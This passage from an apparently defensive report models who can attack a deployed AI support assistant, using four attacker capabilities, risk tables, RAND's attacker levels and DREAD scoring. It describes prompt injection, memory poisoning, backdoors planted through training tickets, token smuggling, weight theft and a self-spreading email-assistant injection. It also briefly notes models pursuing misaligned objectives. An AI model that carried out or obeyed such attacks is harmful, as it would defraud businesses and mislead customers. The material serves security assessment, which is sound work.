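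| Copy made by distillation → better prompts for the original | The copy shares the original's weaknesses | Conjecture |
| Query access → memory shared with other users | The agent saves past cases for everyone | Laboratory |
| Resource control → a user's private memory | The assistant saves claims from a document | Production for saving; laboratory for later effects |
| Control of a web page → training data | A developer collects the page | Production for collection; laboratory for changes to a model |
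| Query access → a chat model's training data | The owner trains on conversations | Conjecture as an attack |
| Control of a teacher → a student's behaviour | A developer trains on the teacher's outputs | Laboratory, partly through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface |
| Training-data control → chosen weight updates | Training turns examples into updates | Proof for simple models; laboratory for image classifiers |

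Attackers can chain these steps, but each one can fail. If a planted page has a 10% chance of entering a dataset, the data has a 20% chance of changing the model, and the attacker has a 50% chance of exploiting the change, the whole chain works 1% of the time. Every conversion also depends on a decision by the system's owner, such as sharing memory between users or training on unreviewed logs, and the owner can prevent the conversion by reversing that decision.

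### Why there is only a partial ranking

One capability is at least as strong as another if it gives the attacker an equal or better chance for every goal, on every system and with every budget. Some comparisons pass this test. Adding a capability never makes an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it. Sending arbitrary updates is at least as strong as supplying data in the same training process, and writing directly to an agent's memory is at least as strong as persuading the agent to write there. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AgentPoison, which assumes direct access to the memory, and MINJA. The paper's own attack, EvoBreak, uses a series of tasks that each look harmless.

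Neither query access nor resource control gives an attacker everything the other does, so which is stronger depends on the attacker's goal. A customer who can chat with a support assistant may be able to recover an address from an old ticket, while someone who can only edit a help page never sees the assistant's replies. But the person editing the page can influence a stranger's conversation, which the customer normally can't.

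Someone who can set a deployed model's weights can produce any behaviour that poisoned training could, but model control does not provide every other capability. In the direct version of *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, the attacker controlled how the model learned but still needed queries to read the secrets. If ordinary software copied the refund period straight from the returns page, an attacker could change the period by editing that page but not by changing only the model.

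Bouaziz and colleagues place attacks on a chart with the attacker's knowledge on one axis and their freedom to act on the other. An attacker who knows every weight but can submit poison only once has more knowledge but less freedom than one who knows little but can act at every step, so neither is stronger in general.

The order also varies between systems. If an assistant shares one memory between users instead of keeping a separate memory for each, a customer with query access gains some of the influence over other users that normally requires resource control.

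Even where capabilities can be ranked by strength, the ranking doesn't show which attack is most likely. Bouaziz and colleagues note that gradient attacks can affect far fewer systems than data poisoning can. Very few people can change a supplier's model weights, while almost anyone can post a comment on a web page.

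## Assessing a deployed system by what attackers control

An organisation can use the four capabilities to assess a system it already runs. The assessment has five steps:

1. List the parts of the system.
2. List who can read each part and who can change it.
3. Convert that access into capabilities.
4. Look up the attacks that each capability allows, for example in NIST's taxonomy.
5. Choose controls that remove a capability or limit the harm it can do.

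The online retailer's list would start with the model's weights, the old support tickets, the fine-tuning account, the system prompt, the help pages, customers' emails, the chat box and the refund function. It should also include non-AI parts, such as the mail server. If the assistant looks up a customer's emails by sender address, a stranger who forges that address can put text into the customer's conversations.

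Read access and write access need separate entries. An employee who can read the old tickets but not edit them can't poison the model, but could leak every address in the tickets without using the model.

The table shows the result, assuming the refund function checks that an order belongs to the customer in the conversation, is no more than thirty days old and hasn't already been refunded.

| Actor | Capability | Amount of control | Worst outcome | Control | Remaining risk |
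|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in the chat | Query access | Any wording, 50 messages a day | Refunds they aren't owed; a stranger's address from an old ticket | Refund checks; addresses removed before training | Refund for a kettle that wasn't broken; addresses the removal missed |
| Sender of a forged email | Resource control | One email, read in one customer's conversations | Customer pays on a fake website | Mail server rejects forged senders | Email from a hijacked account |
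| Help-page editor | Resource control | A whole page, read in any conversation | Every customer hears the wrong refund terms | Second employee approves edits | Errors that both employees miss |
| Writer of old tickets | Training-data control | The complaint in each ticket, but not the reply | Backdoor that requests refunds | Limit on tickets per customer; refund checks | Planted behaviour other than refunds |
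| Employee with the fine-tuning account | Training-data control; model control | The whole dataset and the model in use | A replacement model that works for the employee | Second employee approves each model; refund checks | Changes that no test covers |
| Web author | Training-data control | A few pages among trillions of tokens | Backdoor in the supplier's model | Refund checks | Planted behaviour other than refunds |
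| Model supplier | All except resource control | The weights and every input | Copies of all conversations; a changed model | Contract; less customer data in each input | Nearly all of it |

The refund checks, which appear in four rows, also cap the loss. A customer with two recent $40 orders can gain at most $80, so the retailer has little reason to spend thousands of dollars stopping every jailbreak aimed at a refund. But none of these controls checks what the assistant tells customers, so wrong or slanted answers remain possible in every row.

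### Changing one design choice at a time

The next table shows four changes, each applied separately to the same system. In the first, the retailer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers instead of renting one.

| Actor | Open weights | No output scores | No customer email | Staff approve refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in the chat | Can practise on a similar model | No change | No change | Fewer improper refunds |
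| Sender of a forged email | Can practise on a similar model | No change | Row disappears | No change |
| Help-page editor | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Writer of old tickets | No change | No change | No change | Fewer improper refunds |
| Employee with the fine-tuning account | Can edit weights directly | No change | No change | Fewer improper refunds |
| Web author | No change | No change | No change | Fewer improper refunds |
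| Model supplier | Loses access after the download | No change | Sees less customer data | No change |

If the retailer runs an open-weights model on its own servers, the supplier can no longer access conversations. The table then needs a new row for the server administrators, who can replace the weight file. These are a few employees whose work the retailer can inspect, which it can't do with a large supplier.

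Removing output scores can defend against membership inference, but it does nothing for this system because the chat box never showed them. It would matter if someone stole the key that the retailer's software uses to call the supplier's interface.

Requiring staff to approve refunds leaves all of an attacker's capabilities in place but limits what the attacker can achieve with them. If the assistant requests 2,000 refunds a day and each check takes a minute, checking them all takes about 33 hours of staff time a day. If staff check only refunds above $100, and 5% of refunds are that large, the work falls to 100 minutes, but a careful attacker will ask for $99. Staff also need to see the order record itself, because an attacker who misled the assistant may also mislead staff who read only its summary.

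### Attackers who can buy access

The four categories describe what an attacker can touch, but not what they could pay to touch. A customer without a login to the fine-tuning account may be able to bribe someone who has one. The formal model used earlier holds the capability C fixed and limits only the budget B. If price(C) is the cost of acquiring a capability, the attacker's best chance becomes

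W(B) = max V(C, B − price(C)), over all C with price(C) ≤ B

Suppose the chat box is free to use and an employee would hand over the fine-tuning account for $20,000. An attacker with $500 can use only the chat box and email, while one with $50,000 can buy the account, replace the model, and spend the remaining $30,000 on making the replacement convincing.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC):

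- OC1 covers attempts by amateurs.
- OC2 covers professional criminals who look for easy targets.
- OC3 covers a wide mixture, including organised criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees.
- OC4 covers routine operations by states with strong cyber forces.
- OC5 covers the operations to which those states give top priority.

The levels describe operations, so the same agency can run one operation at OC4 and another at OC5. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

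RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to getting an accomplice hired. It then scored each method from 1 to 5 for every attacker level, OC1 to OC5. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available protection. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has stopped every attack criminals can mount may therefore still be vulnerable to a state.

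Part of the reason is that states reuse what they build. If a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, an agency that uses it against 50 targets pays $10,000 per target. States also have powers that money alone doesn't buy, and RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services act against organisations within its borders.

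Some access is cheap, though: RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) used the same five levels to study the theft of research techniques, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible at all five levels, even for amateurs.

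The retailer can use RAND's levels but not its scores, which apply only to stealing weights. RAND excluded training-data poisoning, and it excluded prompt injection unless the injection leads to running code. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, and most thought the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. The levels still help the retailer decide which attackers to plan for. Hardly any state would run an operation to obtain retail refunds. The supplier's weights are a more attractive target, since training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The retailer depends on the supplier to protect those weights.

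For prompts, the resource that matters is often how much searching an attacker can do. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) describes a CAISI system that uses evolutionary search to improve attacks on agents and measures how much effort each model takes to exploit. A company could use such a measurement to compare models by the effort an attacker needs, which a single success rate doesn't show.

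### Scoring the risks

Once a company has a table of attacks, it has to decide which to deal with first. The DREAD method scores each attack on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) applied it to fifty attacks on language models used in education. They rated four as critical, all of which an attacker can mount through a chat box: adversarial prompts, direct injection, multi-step jailbreaks and token smuggling, which splits forbidden words into pieces.

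Published experiments support part of this rating. Anyone can try these attacks and many people know about them, so high scores for exploitability and discoverability are reasonable. High scores for damage and affected users are harder to justify without knowing what the system can do. A student who jailbreaks a tutoring program may only get an offensive essay. Instructions hidden in coursework could change the marks a grading assistant gives, but that is indirect injection, which is not among the four.

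The evidence is also getting old. Zahid and colleagues searched databases for papers from 2020 to 2024, and a red-team study of two 2026 models found that fixed disguises, which arguably include token smuggling, now rarely work. Zahid's team also says it assessed the quality of the studies it selected, but it did not report the results, so readers can't easily tell which ratings are based on strong experiments.

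A more general problem is that DREAD can count ease several times. An attack that needs only a prompt will tend to be reproducible, exploitable and discoverable, although Zahid and colleagues call the five criteria independent. If an assessor weights the criteria equally, as is common, ease makes up three-fifths of the result. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Attack on the retailer | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
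|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in the chat | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Replaced model | 9 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5.8 |

Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by its cost, can give the opposite order. If 1,000 jailbreaks a year cost the retailer $5 each, it loses $5,000. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone replaces the model, at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $2,000, and jailbreaks are again the bigger problem. Nobody at the retailer knows whether 1% or 0.1% is right, but the calculation shows that the order depends on this probability, which an average of 5.8 does not.

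RAND's scores are also expert judgements, which RAND calls a conceptual centre of opinion rather than a mathematical average. They are easier to challenge than an overall severity rating because RAND states what each score estimates and what kind of victim company it assumes.

### What fits the four categories badly

The retailer's table has no row for the software around the model. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, used a genuine package of the same name from its own index, but the installer gave priority to the public index. Smith and Ingram describe how the malicious package sent out user names, system files and the contents of users' home directories. The attacker didn't need to alter training data, documents or weights, or to query a model.

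Hardware can leak a model as well as corrupt it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the device running them. This attacker reads the weights without changing them, which NIST's definition of model control doesn't cover. The definition also doesn't cover someone who copies a closed model's weight file, although they gain full control over their own copy.

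Insiders may have any of the four capabilities, and also access that isn't on the list. An employee who can read the assistant's logs can see every customer's conversations without attacking anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list insiders who prevent a rollback, so that a faulty version stays in use. They recommend separation of duties, which means that no one person can both make a change and approve it.

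Tools are harder to classify because they involve several kinds of access. Anyone who controls the text a tool returns has resource control, while the tool's code is ordinary software. A flaw disclosed in 2023 affected LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other programs. Its component for solving arithmetic problems passed text to a Python command that executes code, so an attacker could run their own code. Someone with only query access could therefore gain control of the machine.

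A tool's permissions matter even if no attacker can change them. An injected sentence that is harmless in a chatbot with no tools is serious in an agent that can write to a database. The four categories cover only the attacker's access, so the retailer has to enter the system's own permissions in its table as part of the worst outcome.

Long-term memory fits under resource control, as long as the retailer also records how long planted text lasts and which customers' conversations can retrieve it. Both details belong under the amount of control.

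The categories fit least well when several agents work together, because each agent's output becomes another's input. An attacker who fools one agent can send messages in its name to others, which may trust a fellow agent more than a customer. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes an email assistant send similar emails to everyone in its user's contact list. Whether this spreads depends on the average number of new assistants that each affected one infects:

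R = n × p

Here n is the number of assistants that each infected assistant reaches, and p is the chance that each recipient follows the instruction. If every assistant reaches 40 others and 5% of them comply, R is 2, and an attack that starts with one infected assistant infects about 1,000 more in the tenth round of emails. If 2% comply, R is 0.8 and the attack dies out. Limiting each assistant to ten recipients would also stop it, even at 5%. An assessor couldn't work this out from a list of who controls which document.

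### New categories or ordinary computer security

People who work from a checklist tend to miss what isn't on it, which is the argument for new categories. Smith and Ingram argue that traditional security assessments often overlook risks particular to AI. A security team that watches for stolen files may not notice an intruder who only makes the model's answers worse. NIST's list for predictive AI includes source-code control, so its omission from the generative list isn't a matter of principle. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attacks by more specific kinds of access, including control of tool descriptions, write access to a document collection and access to the deployment.

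The argument for treating these problems as ordinary computer security is that the defences already exist. The fake torchtriton package would have stolen the same files from a program that didn't use AI, and checking where the package came from would have stopped it in either case. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on platforms to ordinary cybersecurity, but they advise organisations to consider the whole attack surface, including software, networks and storage. An attack that the taxonomy leaves out may therefore still belong in an assessment.

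A practical test of whether a part of the system or a type of attack needs its own AI category is whether the defence would change if ordinary software replaced the model. For libraries, hardware and most insider attacks, the defence would change little, so a new category would mainly duplicate existing work. It would change a great deal for tools, memory and groups of agents, because text that passes through them can redirect the model. These need their own entries in an assessment, but they may not need new attacker capabilities, since resource control covers most of the text involved. The assessment still lacks a description of how much authority the system has and where its output goes.

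### NIST's work in 2026

NIST has mostly built on its existing security guidance while asking what it needs to add for agents. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides from 14 January, reports that security managers were already overloaded and asked NIST not to duplicate existing work. The planned Cyber AI Profile therefore applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The support assistant belongs mainly in the first area. At the time of the workshop, the profile was a preliminary draft, with a full public draft and a final version still to come.

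NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. One planned overlay covers agents. With this approach, security staff can protect libraries, logins and servers using rules they already know, and turn to the overlay for the additional risks of agents.

NIST began its work on those additional risks by asking for help in a January notice in the Federal Register. The notice describes some current measures as established practice, such as zero-trust design, in which no component is trusted merely because of its location in the network. It describes others as novel, including designs that rely on trusted models. The notice also mentions models that pursue misaligned objectives, a danger that can arise without an attacker and that no list of attacker capabilities would reveal.

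By 27 March, NIST had received about 400 replies and held a workshop to develop taxonomies of how agents use tools, one of the areas the four categories cover least. It listed upcoming guidelines on agent security and guidance for developers on preventing distillation. For AI data centres, it planned to look for gaps in existing standards before drafting a new baseline. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers interaction among multiple agents and methods for testing their security.

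CAISI's tests suggest why the two kinds of security are hard to separate. According to NIST, CAISI staff reported vulnerabilities to three leading US AI companies and built complete exploit chains, in which one flaw gives access to the next, to find out how difficult the attacks were. OpenAI credited them with discovering a chain that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode. All three companies fixed the flaws.
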